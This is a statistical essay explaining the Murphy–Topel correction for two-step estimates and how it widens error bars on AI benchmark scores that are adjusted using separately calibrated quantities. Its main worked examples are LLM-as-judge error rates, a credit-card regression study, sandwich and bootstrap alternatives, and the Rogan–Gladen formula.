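# The Murphy–Topel correction and error bars on AI capability scores calibrated on separate data

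## What the error bar on a calibrated score has to include

The Murphy–Topel correction computes the standard error of an estimate that depends on an earlier estimate. A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. The method comes from economics, where researchers often estimate something they can't observe directly, such as people's expectations, and then use the result in a second calculation as if they had measured it. *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* (Murphy and Topel, 1985) showed that hypothesis tests that ignore the first step's sampling error are biased, even in large samples, and gave a general method for correcting the standard errors.

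AI capability scores often depend on estimates made from separate data. For example, a language model may grade the answers, and the evaluators then adjust the score for the grader's error rate, which they measured on a different batch of answers. Estimates of a question's difficulty, or of the time a person needs for a task, may come from an earlier study. Errors in these estimates affect the final score, but the error bar often doesn't account for them.

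### A score on 400 questions

Suppose a model answers 400 independent questions and gets 240 right. Its score is 60%, and the standard error of that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}} \approx 0.024,$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors to each side gives a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 65%. If the evaluators could repeat the exercise many times with fresh questions from the same source, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the model's true accuracy. That share is the interval's coverage.

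The usual justification for this arithmetic in AI evaluation comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite population of similar questions, and estimates the average score over that population. The 2.4 points then include variation from the choice of questions, since another 400 might have been a little easier or harder. They also include variation in the answers, because a language model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

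Whether the error bar should include the variation from sampling questions depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider set of similar questions). For a claim about the 400 questions alone, the formula above gives too wide an interval. Most people who quote a score mean something more general, and the formula is the right starting point for their claims.

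The 2.4 points do not account for grading mistakes, questions that leaked into the model's training data, or error in any number brought into the calculation from elsewhere.

### Adding a calibration step

Now suppose that nobody has checked the 400 answers by hand. Instead, a judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, has marked 240 of them correct. This judge never passes a wrong answer, but it marks some right ones wrong, perhaps because of odd wording. Real judges err in both directions, but allowing only one kind of error keeps the arithmetic short. To find out how many right answers the judge misses, the evaluators run it on 100 other answers that people have already found to be correct, and it marks 80 of them correct.

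Estimating the judge's recognition rate is the calibration step. The 100 answers are the calibration data, and they are also held-out items because the evaluators used them only for this step. The 400 answers used to score the model are the test data. The recognition rate is a nuisance parameter, meaning that evaluators need it only to calculate the score. If the judge recognises 80% of right answers and passed 60% of all answers, the model's accuracy is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

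The standard error of that 75% has to include the uncertainty in the 80% recognition rate, which has a standard error of 4 points by the same square-root formula as before. Another 100 held-out answers might have given a recognition rate of 76% or 84%, and the same test data would then have produced a score of 79% or 71%. The naive standard error is calculated as if the 80% were exact, by dividing the 2.4 points by 0.80, which gives about 3.1 points.

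The effect of those 4 points on the final score depends on how strongly the score reacts to the recognition rate. The derivative measures this as the change in the score per unit of change in the rate, for a very small change. Raising the recognition rate from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the score from 75% to about 74.1%, a drop of roughly 0.93 points. The exact derivative at 0.80 is −0.60 / 0.80², or about −0.94, so an error of 4 points in the recognition rate becomes an error of about 3.75 points in the score.

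The general rule for independent data is that the total variance (the square of the standard error) equals the variance from the test data, plus the squared derivative of the final estimate with respect to the calibrated quantity, times the variance of that quantity:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; V_{\text{test}} + \left(\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial \gamma}\right)^{2} \operatorname{Var}(\hat\gamma).$$

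Here θ is the final score, γ is the calibrated quantity, hats mark estimates, and $V_{\text{test}}$ is the square of the naive standard error. In the example, the corrected standard error is $\sqrt{3.06^2 + 3.75^2}$, or about 4.8 points. The corrected 95% interval runs from about 66% to 84%, compared with 69% to 81% for the naive interval. An interval as narrow as the naive one would contain the true accuracy only about 78% of the time.

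The squares add because the two errors are independent. Sometimes they push the score the same way and sometimes they cancel, so their product averages zero. If some answers were used for both calibration and testing, the errors could be correlated, and the formula would need a cross term, which can make the total larger or smaller. Murphy and Topel's full formula includes that term and uses matrices to handle many nuisance parameters at once.

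Statisticians call this way of carrying an error through a formula the delta method. It replaces a curve with its tangent line at the estimate. The score curves only gently as the recognition rate varies around 0.80, so the approximation is close there. At a rate of 0.76, the exact score is 78.9% and the line gives 78.8%. The approximation would be worse with only ten held-out answers. The recognition rate would then have a standard error of almost 13 points, and at one standard error below 0.80, the exact score is 89% while the line gives 87%. Physical scientists use the same approximation. In its guidelines on measurement uncertainty, NIST calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty and calls the derivatives sensitivity coefficients.

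More test questions do not solve the problem. With 4,000 questions instead of 400, and the same 100 held-out answers, the naive standard error drops to 1.0 point, but the corrected one drops only to 3.9. The naive interval then covers the true accuracy only about 38% of the time, so the larger benchmark makes the error bar much more misleading. Enlarging both data sets in the same proportion would shrink both standard errors, but the naive one would remain too small by the same factor. This is why, as Murphy and Topel wrote, the bias in the tests persists in large samples.

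All of this concerns variance, the scatter of an estimate from one sample to the next. Bias pushes the estimate the same way in every sample, and a wider error bar does not remove it. If the held-out answers were short and easy to grade, and the judge recognises only 70% of the right answers in the test data, the model's true accuracy is about 86%. A thousand more short held-out answers would only narrow the interval around 75%. In its guidelines, NIST tells its scientists to correct for each systematic effect they recognise, and then to count the uncertainty of the correction.

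A similar distinction applies to risk thresholds, the levels of capability or estimated risk at which a developer or regulator has said that something must change. A threshold of 70% has no sampling error if the developer simply picked that number, but a threshold set at the average score of 30 experts is an estimate with its own standard error.

### What the guidance on error bars covers

Most later work still starts from Miller's paper, which is nearly all about getting $V_{\text{test}}$ right. Its best-known warning is that related questions should be treated as clusters. Reading-comprehension benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will tend to miss all of them, so the questions are not independent. On the DROP benchmark, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against 0.44 for the simple formula. Miller also recommends asking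 each question several times. If question difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. To compare two models, Miller advises using the difference between their scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation due to which questions were sampled cancels.

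The paper uses data from earlier evaluations only to plan how many questions a new one needs. The score itself doesn't depend on a nuisance parameter from a separate fit, so its variance has no second term. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a framework of this kind takes the grader's labels as true.

Much of the work since then has extended the same half of the problem. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures how much noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from the model's varying answers. In paired comparisons the answers usually contribute more, so repeated attempts are more valuable than one might guess. Wang also warns against error bars that come only from rerunning the same questions, because these leave out the noise from the choice of questions. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in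 *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, generalises the paired and clustered formulas to more than two models, and the software library *evalci* (2026) packages such formulas for everyday use. Its developers re-analysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were not statistically significant.

In simulations of small benchmarks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that the usual 95% interval covered the truth only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The interval also has zero width when a model gets every question right. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which work better on small samples. They studied test data, but the problem probably matters more for calibration data, because human labels are expensive and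 calibration sets are often small. If the judge in the example had recognised all 100 held-out answers, the square-root formula would have put the error of the calibration step at zero, even though a judge that misses 3% of right answers will recognise all 100 about one time in twenty.

Error bars can also omit the variance that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that naive standard errors were 53 to 70% too small in two applications once these choices were counted as sources of variance. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage at 100 matches but only 78% at 2,000. As in the worked example, adding items shrinks only the part of the error that the interval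 includes. Messing's correction is not a calibration in the sense used here, because the target in the Chatbot Arena experiment was the average verdict of three judges over five prompts. Whether the judges are right is, as Messing says, a separate question that needs human labels or an answer key.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, comes closer, using separate data to estimate a quantity that sets the interval's width but doesn't change the score. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. With 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten, but the ordinary interval's width hardly changed. Qiu used pilot data to estimate how similar the variants of a template are, and widened the intervals accordingly. For ordinary accuracy, this raised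 coverage to 93–98% when the problems were concentrated in fewer templates. For a score that allows 16 attempts per problem, coverage reached only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Qiu names two possible causes but cannot fully separate them. One is that the pilot estimated the similarity poorly, and a larger pilot did raise coverage somewhat. Qiu calculates the widening factor as if the pilot's estimate were exact, so the intervals don't account for error in that estimate.

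Work that explicitly accounts for a separately fitted calibration mainly concerns LLM judges. Lee and colleagues correct a judge's raw score with error rates measured on human-labelled answers, and their variance formula has terms for both the test data and the calibration data. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, provides software that uses a small set of human labels to correct scores, intervals and significance tests. Arawjo notes that existing recommendations mostly assume large benchmarks and offer little guidance on judge scores, and cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that corrections to judge scores are limited by the judge's reliability and, when comparing models, by the stability of the calibration.

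*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to check the grader for bias and to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, which provides the calibration data. Interpreting the results is outside its scope, so an evaluator who follows it will have a measured error rate but no instructions on how the uncertainty in that rate affects the score.

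The statistical models in NIST's February report avoid the problem for question difficulty by estimating it together with the AI systems' abilities, from a single set of results. There is then no earlier step whose error could be left out. Joint estimation is often the cleaner solution where it is possible, but it needs all the data in one place. An evaluator who takes difficulties or human task times from someone else's published study may have only the estimates and perhaps their standard errors. Murphy and Topel designed their procedure to work even where joint estimation is inappropriate or computationally infeasible.

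## A credit-card study that shows how the correction works

Murphy and Topel developed their correction for regressions, which estimate how an outcome depends on a set of explanatory variables, called regressors. They addressed cases where one regressor is a prediction from an earlier model, such as the inflation that people expected last year. Ordinary software reports naive standard errors in these cases. Murphy and Topel gave two examples from then-recent research in which the correction strongly affected the hypothesis tests.

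Hardin (2002), in *The robust variance estimator for two-stage models*, works through a small example with data from William Greene's textbook *Econometric Analysis*. The outcome is the number of derogatory reports, such as records of missed payments, on a credit-card applicant's file. Most applicants have none, but counts of up to ten are not unusual. The first step is a logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It uses the applicant's age, income, home ownership and self-employment to predict whether the company accepts the application. The second step is a Poisson regression, which models counts. It relates the number of reports to age, income, monthly expenditure and the probability of acceptance predicted in the first step.

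The logistic regression is the calibration step, and its coefficients are the nuisance parameters. Both steps use the same 100 applicants, so this case is more complicated than the judge example, where the held-out answers were separate from the test data.

### Deriving the correction

Most estimates, including averages and regression coefficients, solve an equation in which a sum over the data equals zero. The judge's estimated recognition rate $\hat\gamma$ solves $\sum_j (x_j - \gamma) = 0$, where $x_j$ is 1 if the judge passes held-out answer $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The model's estimated accuracy $\hat\theta$ then solves $\sum_i (y_i - \hat\gamma\,\theta) = 0$, where $y_i$ is 1 if the judge passes test answer $i$. The general form is

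$$\sum_j m_j(\hat\gamma) = 0, \qquad \sum_i g_i(\hat\theta, \hat\gamma) = 0.$$

Newey and McFadden (1994), in *Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, derive the correction by stacking the two equations into one system. The first equation doesn't contain $\theta$, so the calibration step's standard errors need no change.

The next move is to replace each sum by its tangent line at the true values. Let $m$ and $g$ stand for the two sums at those values, $M$ for the derivative of the first sum, and $G_\theta$ and $G_\gamma$ for the derivatives of the second sum with respect to $\theta$ and $\gamma$. Then

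$$0 \approx m + M(\hat\gamma - \gamma), \qquad 0 \approx g + G_\theta(\hat\theta - \theta) + G_\gamma(\hat\gamma - \gamma).$$

Solving the second equation for the error in the final estimate gives

$$\hat\theta - \theta \;\approx\; -G_\theta^{-1}\left[\,g + G_\gamma(\hat\gamma - \gamma)\right].$$

The term with $g$ is the error that would remain if the evaluators knew $\gamma$ exactly. The other term is the calibration error multiplied by $-G_\theta^{-1}G_\gamma$, the derivative of the final estimate with respect to the nuisance parameter. In the judge example, $G_\theta$ is −400 × 0.80 = −320 and $G_\gamma$ is −400 × 0.75 = −300, so the derivative is −300/320, or −0.94, as before.

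The variance of this error has a part from each term and a part from their covariance. Murphy and Topel's version applies when both steps use maximum likelihood, a method that picks the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. The sums $m$ and $g$ are then derivatives of log-likelihoods (the logarithms of those probabilities). If the models are correct, the variance of such a derivative equals minus the expected second derivative. With this equality, the variance of the final estimates becomes

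$$V_2 + V_2\left(C V_1 C' - R V_1 C' - C V_1 R'\right)V_2,$$

where a prime means that rows and columns change places. The four matrices are:

- $V_1$, the variance matrix of the nuisance parameters, with their squared standard errors on the diagonal and their covariances elsewhere;
- $V_2$, the naive variance matrix of the final estimates, which treats the nuisance parameters as exact;
- $C$, which measures how strongly the second equation reacts to the nuisance parameters. It is the expected product of two derivatives of the second log-likelihood, one with respect to the final parameters and one with respect to the nuisance parameters, and it equals $-G_\gamma$;
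- $R$, which measures whether the errors of the two steps move together. It is the expected product of the second log-likelihood's derivative with respect to the final parameters and the first log-likelihood's derivative with respect to the nuisance parameters.

The term $V_2 C V_1 C' V_2$ is the matrix version of the squared derivative times the variance. The two terms containing $R$ are the cross term. Some papers, such as *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* (2026), write these two terms with plus signs because they define the derivative matrix with the opposite sign.

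### Standard errors for 100 applicants

Hardin calculated three standard errors for each coefficient in the Poisson regression. The third comes from the sandwich method, an alternative to the Murphy–Topel formula that relies less on the models being correct.

| Regressor | Coefficient | Naive | Murphy–Topel | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.110 | 0.099 |
| Income | 0.045 | 0.174 | 0.438 | 0.362 |
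| Monthly expenditure | −0.0069 | 0.0020 | 0.0043 | 0.0030 |
| Predicted acceptance | 4.63 | 3.66 | 10.83 | 8.20 |
| Constant | −6.32 | 3.93 | 9.66 | 7.96 |

The Murphy–Topel standard errors are two to three times the naive ones. With the naive errors, only the coefficient on expenditure looks statistically significant. Its z value, the coefficient divided by its standard error, is 3.4, far above the usual cutoff of 1.96. The Murphy–Topel correction lowers it to about 1.6, and the sandwich correction lowers it to 2.3. A researcher would therefore still call the link between spending and derogatory reports significant with the sandwich correction, but not with Murphy–Topel.

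Although expenditure isn't in the logistic regression, its standard error grows because the Poisson regression estimates all its coefficients together. Different predicted probabilities of acceptance would have changed the coefficients on both acceptance and expenditure.

The corrections are large partly because the first step is weak. With 100 applicants, the four variables in the logistic regression are not jointly significant at the 5% level, so $V_1$ is large. They are also large because predicted acceptance has a coefficient of 4.63 in the second model. Errors in the predictions matter more when this coefficient is larger, and $C$ is proportional to it. *Two-step estimation of latent trait models* (2023), on models that infer a hidden trait from answers to several questions, reports the same pattern in simulations, where the uncertainty from the first step made up most of the total when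 the association in the second step was strong.

The coefficient of 4.63 is very uncertain. If its true value were zero, $C$ would also be zero, and the naive standard error for expenditure would be correct. Newey and McFadden point out that researchers can therefore use the naive standard error to test whether a predicted regressor belongs in the model. Here that test gives a z value of 1.27, so we can't rule out that the right correction for expenditure is zero. I take the doubling as a sign that the naive interval is unsafe, not as a precise measure of how much too narrow it is.

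The correction made little difference in a larger study with a stronger first step. Terza (2016), in *Simpler standard errors for two-stage optimization estimators*, re-analysed data on 1,388 births to estimate the effect of smoking during pregnancy on birthweight. The first step predicts how much the mother smoked from variables that include the parents' schooling and the cigarette tax, and the second step uses the difference between her actual and predicted smoking. The correction changed the t value for smoking (the same kind of ratio as z) from −4.08 to −3.68. Every regressor that was significant before the correction remained significant.

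### The sandwich alternative

The sandwich method gets its name from its formula, $A^{-1}BA^{-1\prime}$, in which $B$ sits between $A^{-1}$ and its transpose. $B$ is the observed scatter of the terms in the estimating equations, and $A$ is the matrix of their derivatives. Unlike the Murphy–Topel formula, the sandwich method doesn't assume that the scatter and the derivatives match as they would under a correct likelihood. It needs only the two estimating equations, not a likelihood. *Two-Stage Estimation of Population Abundance with Robust Inference under Interacting Survey Protocols* (2026) uses a version for two-step estimates under the name "hamburger" variance.

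With correct models and plenty of data, the two methods give the same answer. The gap in the credit-card example could be chance, since there are only 100 applicants, or it could mean that the Poisson model is wrong. The model assumes that a count's variance equals its mean, but real counts are often more spread out. In Hardin's calculation, the Murphy–Topel matrix $C$ weights each applicant by the squared difference between the actual and predicted counts, whereas the main part of the sandwich version uses the predicted count. If the counts are too spread out for a Poisson model, the first weight is too large on average, which would inflate the Murphy–Topel correction. The choice of estimate for $V_1$ also matters in a sample this small. Greene's textbook used a different estimate, which is also valid in large samples, and got different corrected standard errors.

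Hardin compared the methods on simulated data, where the true values were known. Each simulation used a logistic first step followed by a linear regression, with 10,000 repetitions at each of six sample sizes. In one version the model was correct. In the other, the scatter around the regression line depended on one of the regressors, which violates the assumption of equal error variance. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for that regressor's coefficient.

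| Sample size | Correct model: Murphy–Topel | Correct model: sandwich | Unequal variance: Murphy–Topel | Unequal variance: sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93.6% | 92.3% | 85.4% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 94.4% | 94.0% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 88.3% | 95.0% |

When the model is correct, the Murphy–Topel and sandwich methods perform similarly. When the variance is unequal, the Murphy–Topel interval for one coefficient still covers the true value only 88.3% of the time at a sample size of 1,000, so more data does not fix the low coverage. Both methods had close to 95% coverage for the other coefficients at that size. The sandwich method's drawback is that its standard errors vary more from one data set to the next in small samples.

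Terza argues against the sandwich estimator because the two methods are equally robust under the assumptions of two-step maximum likelihood and the Murphy–Topel formula is easier to calculate. That is true when those assumptions hold, but Hardin's second simulation covers a case where they fail. An evaluator who isn't sure the likelihood is correctly specified, and has more than a few dozen observations, has good reason to prefer the sandwich estimator.

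### Calibration on separate data

When the calibration data and the test data are independent, $R$ is zero, the cross term disappears, and the formula becomes

$$V_2 + V_2 C V_1 C' V_2.$$

This correction either widens an interval or leaves it unchanged. For any one of the final estimates, or any weighted sum of them with weights $a$, it adds $b'V_1 b$ to the variance, where $b = C'V_2 a$. This term is the variance of a weighted sum of the estimated nuisance parameters, so it can't be negative.

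Independence also makes the calculation easier. Newey and McFadden note that standard software usually supplies the naive variance and the first-step variance, so often only the derivative is left to work out. If the two steps share data, the calculation requires the individual observations from both. An evaluator who takes a calibration from someone else's study therefore doesn't need its raw data, provided that the two datasets are independent and the study reports the full matrix $V_1$. Standard errors alone are not enough when there are several nuisance parameters, because the errors in their estimates may reinforce or offset one another.

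Researchers can sometimes drop the cross term even when the two steps share data. Terza argues that it is zero for the most common two-step estimators, because the errors of a correct second model average zero whatever values its regressors take. This makes $R$ zero only if the errors also average zero whatever the first-step data are. They do in the birthweight study, because the second regression accounts for everything in the first. In the credit-card example, however, the first step uses the company's actual decision on each applicant, while the second includes only a prediction of it. If the company rejected people partly because of their derogatory reports, which seems likely, the errors of the two steps are correlated and the cross term should stay.

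How much the correction widens the error bars depends on the sizes of the two data sets. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) gives the large-sample rule that error from the first step becomes negligible if the first-step sample grows faster than the second. In the judge example, using 1,000 held-out answers instead of 100 would reduce the corrected standard error from 4.8 points to 3.3, close to the naive 3.1, so leaving out the correction would do little harm.

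Wan (2024), in *The Influence of Nuisance Parameter Uncertainty on Statistical Inference*, tested the formula for independent data in a simulation. The outcomes followed an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, whose rate depended on two variables through three coefficients. Wan estimated one coefficient, the nuisance parameter, from a calibration set of 50 observations, kept small to make the first-step error easy to see. Wan then fixed that coefficient at its estimate and estimated the other two from a separate data set of 1,000 observations. Finally, Wan drew a 90% confidence ellipse, the two-parameter equivalent of a confidence interval, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times with new data.

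The naive ellipses contained the true values 83.1% of the time and the corrected ones 89.9%. With 1,000 repetitions, coverage varies by about one percentage point by chance, so chance doesn't explain the naive shortfall, and the corrected coverage is indistinguishable from 90%. Wan also estimated all three coefficients together, first from the larger data set and then from both combined, and got coverage of 90.1% and 89.8%. The corrected error bar was therefore about the right size, although 50 observations still give a less precise estimate of the nuisance parameter than 1,000 would.

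### When estimating a nuisance parameter reduces the variance

With shared data, the cross term can be negative and larger in magnitude than the term it offsets. Suppose evaluators have a pool of 800 questions and flip a fair coin to decide whether to use each one. The flips select 420 questions, and the model gets 252 of them right. The evaluators can estimate the model's accuracy using the known selection probability of one half, which means dividing 252 by the expected 400 questions and gives 63%. Or they can estimate the selection probability from the data as 420/800, which means dividing 252 by 420 and gives 60%.

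The second method is better, even though it replaces a known number with an estimate. If more questions are selected by chance than expected, the count of right answers and the estimated probability both rise, so the effect of the surplus cancels. If the true accuracy is 60%, the variance with the known probability is 10.5 squared percentage points. Estimating the probability adds 4.5 through the term $V_2 C V_1 C' V_2$, but the cross term subtracts 9, which leaves 6. The standard error therefore falls from 3.2 points to 2.4.

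Lok (2022), in *How estimating nuisance parameters can reduce the variance (with consistent variance estimation)*, proves a general version of this. The result applies when researchers use maximum likelihood on the same sample to estimate nuisance parameters, such as those describing which patients received a treatment or which data are missing, and the final quantity doesn't depend on them. A standard sandwich interval that ignores this first step is then too wide, if anything. Lok's example compares two antibiotics in 137 patients with resistant infections. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, so the analysis weighted each patient using the estimated probability of receiving the drug they got. The interval for the difference in hospital deaths within 30 days ran from −36.4 to −8.9 percentage points without the correction and was slightly narrower with it, from −35.8 to −9.5.

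Newey and McFadden derive a similar result and call the cases that satisfy its condition "somewhat rare". An evaluator can't use the result to justify leaving out the error from a separate calibration, because independent errors don't cancel systematically.

In some cases the derivative is zero and the correction disappears. Newey and McFadden give a simple way to recognise them. If the final estimate would still approach the truth as the test data grew, even with a slightly wrong calibrated number, then the first step adds nothing to the variance in large samples. The judge's recognition rate does not meet this condition, because a wrong rate gives a wrong accuracy however many questions the model answers.

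A number that affects only precision passes this test. Suppose evaluators know an older model's average score on a very large pool of questions. They can adjust a new model's score for an unusually easy sample by subtracting $b$ times the difference between the older model's score on the sampled questions and its known average. That difference is zero on average, so any fixed value of $b$ gives an estimate that is right on average, and a good value makes the estimate less noisy. If the evaluators estimate $b$ from earlier data, they can ignore the error in $b$. Lok proves this for nuisance parameters included only to increase precision.

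### Repeating both steps with a bootstrap

The bootstrap doesn't require derivatives. It imitates new samples by drawing at random from the existing data with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. For the judge, the evaluators would draw 100 held-out answers from the original 100 and recalculate the recognition rate. They would then draw 400 test answers from the original 400, recalculate the share that the judge passed, and divide that share by the recognition rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. Unlike the interval from the tangent-line formula, it extends a little further above 75% than below, because a low recognition rate raises the score by more than an equally unusual high rate lowers it.

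A bootstrap has to repeat both steps in every resample. Resampling the test answers while keeping the recognition rate at 80% only reproduces the naive standard error. Lok shows that, under mild conditions, a bootstrap that re-estimates the nuisance parameter in every resample gives intervals with the right coverage in large samples.

Resampling should match how the data arose. If the two data sets are separate, evaluators should resample each one separately. If the steps share data, evaluators should run both on the same resample so that the cross term is included. Related observations should stay together, so an evaluator whose questions come in groups should resample whole groups. The documentation of PanelBox, a software package for data that follow the same people or firms over time, similarly recommends resampling whole entities. When the calibration comes from a published study with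 no raw data, evaluators can replace the first resampling with a draw from a normal distribution that has the published estimate as its mean and the published standard error as its standard deviation.

The bootstrap's main drawback is computing time. In one of Lok's examples, a study of when people with HIV should start treatment, the bootstrap took more than eight hours on a large computing cluster, while the formula took a few minutes on a laptop. For a judge's error rate, which is a simple average, the bootstrap takes seconds.

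### What the correction assumes

The formal conditions are similar across this literature. *Plausibly Exogenous Instruments in Probit Models* lists independent observations from one distribution, parameters that the data can determine, smooth functions, and estimates in both steps that approach the true values as the samples grow. The true values also cannot be at the edge of their possible range, which rules out a judge that recognises every right answer.

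Evaluators can relax the independence condition within each data set by using clustered standard errors for $V_1$ and $V_2$. The smoothness condition matters because the derivation replaces curves with tangent lines. It can fail if evaluators use the calibration data to choose a cutoff and count answers graded above it as correct, since a tiny change in the cutoff can change whether several answers count as correct. Newey and McFadden show that the theory often still holds if the expected score changes smoothly with the cutoff, but estimating the derivative then takes more care.

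The standard theory also assumes that the number of nuisance parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2019) showed in *Two-Step Estimation and Inference with Possibly Many Included Covariates* that the final estimate can be biased if that number is large compared with the square root of the sample size.

For capability scores, the assumption most likely to fail is that the calibration holds for the test data. It failed when the held-out answers were easier to grade. Wan's application to exchange rates depends on the same assumption. To model the volatility of the euro against the dollar, Wan took one parameter from a model of the pound against the dollar, reasoning that the two currencies respond to similar economic forces and should follow the same model. The corrected ellipse was larger than the naive one, as expected, but it would have been just as large if the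 parameter's true value differed between the two currencies.

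## A model's accuracy when another model grades the answers

The judge in the opening example erred only by failing some right answers. Real judges also pass wrong ones, so the calibration step has to estimate two rates. Lee and colleagues use the true-positive rate $q_1$, the share of right answers that the judge passes, and the true-negative rate $q_0$, the share of wrong answers that it fails.

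### From the raw score to the corrected score

If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share $q_1$ of its right answers and a share $1-q_0$ of its wrong ones. The expected raw score is therefore

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (1-q_0) + (q_0+q_1-1)\,\theta.$$

For a judge with $q_0 = 0.7$ and $q_1 = 0.9$, the expected raw score is $0.3 + 0.6\,\theta$. A model that gets every question wrong still scores 30%, and a perfect model scores 90%. The raw score is correct only for a model whose true accuracy is 75%. It is too high for weaker models and too low for stronger ones, and a true gain of ten points raises it by only six.

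Solving the equation for $\theta$ and putting in the estimates gives the corrected score:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Statisticians call the denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often. When $J$ is 0, the formula can't estimate the model's accuracy, because the raw score doesn't depend on it.

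Suppose the judge passes 540 of 1,000 test answers. In the calibration data, it passes 90 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is (0.54 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 40%, 14 points below the raw score of 54%.

### The variance, term by term

With $n$ test answers, and $m_0$ wrong and $m_1$ right answers in the calibration data, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected score as

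$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

This is the Murphy–Topel formula for separate data. The first term, $p(1-p)/(nJ^2)$, is the naive variance $V_2$, computed as if the judge's rates were exact. The matrix $V_1$ has $q_0(1-q_0)/m_0$ and $q_1(1-q_1)/m_1$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the two rates come from different answers. The derivative of the corrected score is $(1-\theta)/J$ with respect to $q_0$ and $-\theta/J$ with respect to $q_1$. Multiplying each squared derivative by the matching variance gives the second and third terms. The cross term is zero because no answer belongs to both data sets.

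Lee and colleagues derived the formula differently, by applying the delta method directly. They based their interval on one for disease prevalence that Lang and Reiczigel published in a veterinary medicine journal in 2014.

In the example, the test answers contribute 6.9 squared percentage points to the variance, the true-negative rate contributes 21 and the true-positive rate contributes 4. The naive standard error counts only the test answers, so it is the square root of 6.9, or 2.6 points, while the corrected one is the square root of the total, 31.9, or 5.6 points. The corrected 95% interval runs from about 29% to 51%. The naive interval runs from 35% to 45% and would contain the true accuracy only about 64% of the time.

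Adding test answers reduces only the naive variance of 6.9. With 10,000 answers, the naive standard error falls to 0.8 points, but the corrected one falls only to 5.1. It cannot fall below 5.0, a limit that comes from the calibration data. To halve that limit with the same judge, the evaluators would need 800 human labels instead of 200.

*Noisy but Valid* (Rodrigues, 2026) found a similar loss of performance in tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. Practical tests, which have to estimate the judge's rates, performed significantly worse than an ideal test that uses their exact values. Rodrigues calls the difference the "Oracle Gap".

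Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples. They add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, so a judge that makes no mistakes on the calibration data doesn't get a standard error of zero. In the example, this moves the lower end of the interval only from 29% to 28%. Even with this adjustment, a handful of labels is too few. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. For the film catalogue, the judge's true-negative rate was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected scores were below zero.

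### Tests of the corrected interval

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same rates as in the example, using 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind. They tried 21 true accuracies between 0 and 100%, with 10,000 replications of each. The corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy in close to 95% of replications at every accuracy. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few accuracies. The simulated judge had the same error rates in both data sets, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether real judges' error rates also match.

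Another experiment used votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and the human votes counted as the correct answers. Each of 100 random splits set aside 10% of the votes for calibration. The intervals covered the true rate between 95% and 99% of the time, and their average width was 18 to 27 points, depending on the model.

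When the intervals are that long, corrected scores can rank models less reliably than raw scores. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and 10% of the votes used for calibration, the raw scores put all six models in the right order in 86% of the splits, and the corrected scores did so in only 46%. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected scores gave the right order more often than the raw scores, in 75% of the splits against 61%. For a weaker judge, Gemini 3 Flash, correction helped even with 10%. The raw scores never gave the right order, and the corrected scores gave it in 37% of the splits. The correction removes bias but adds noise, so it helps when the bias is large or there is plenty of calibration data.

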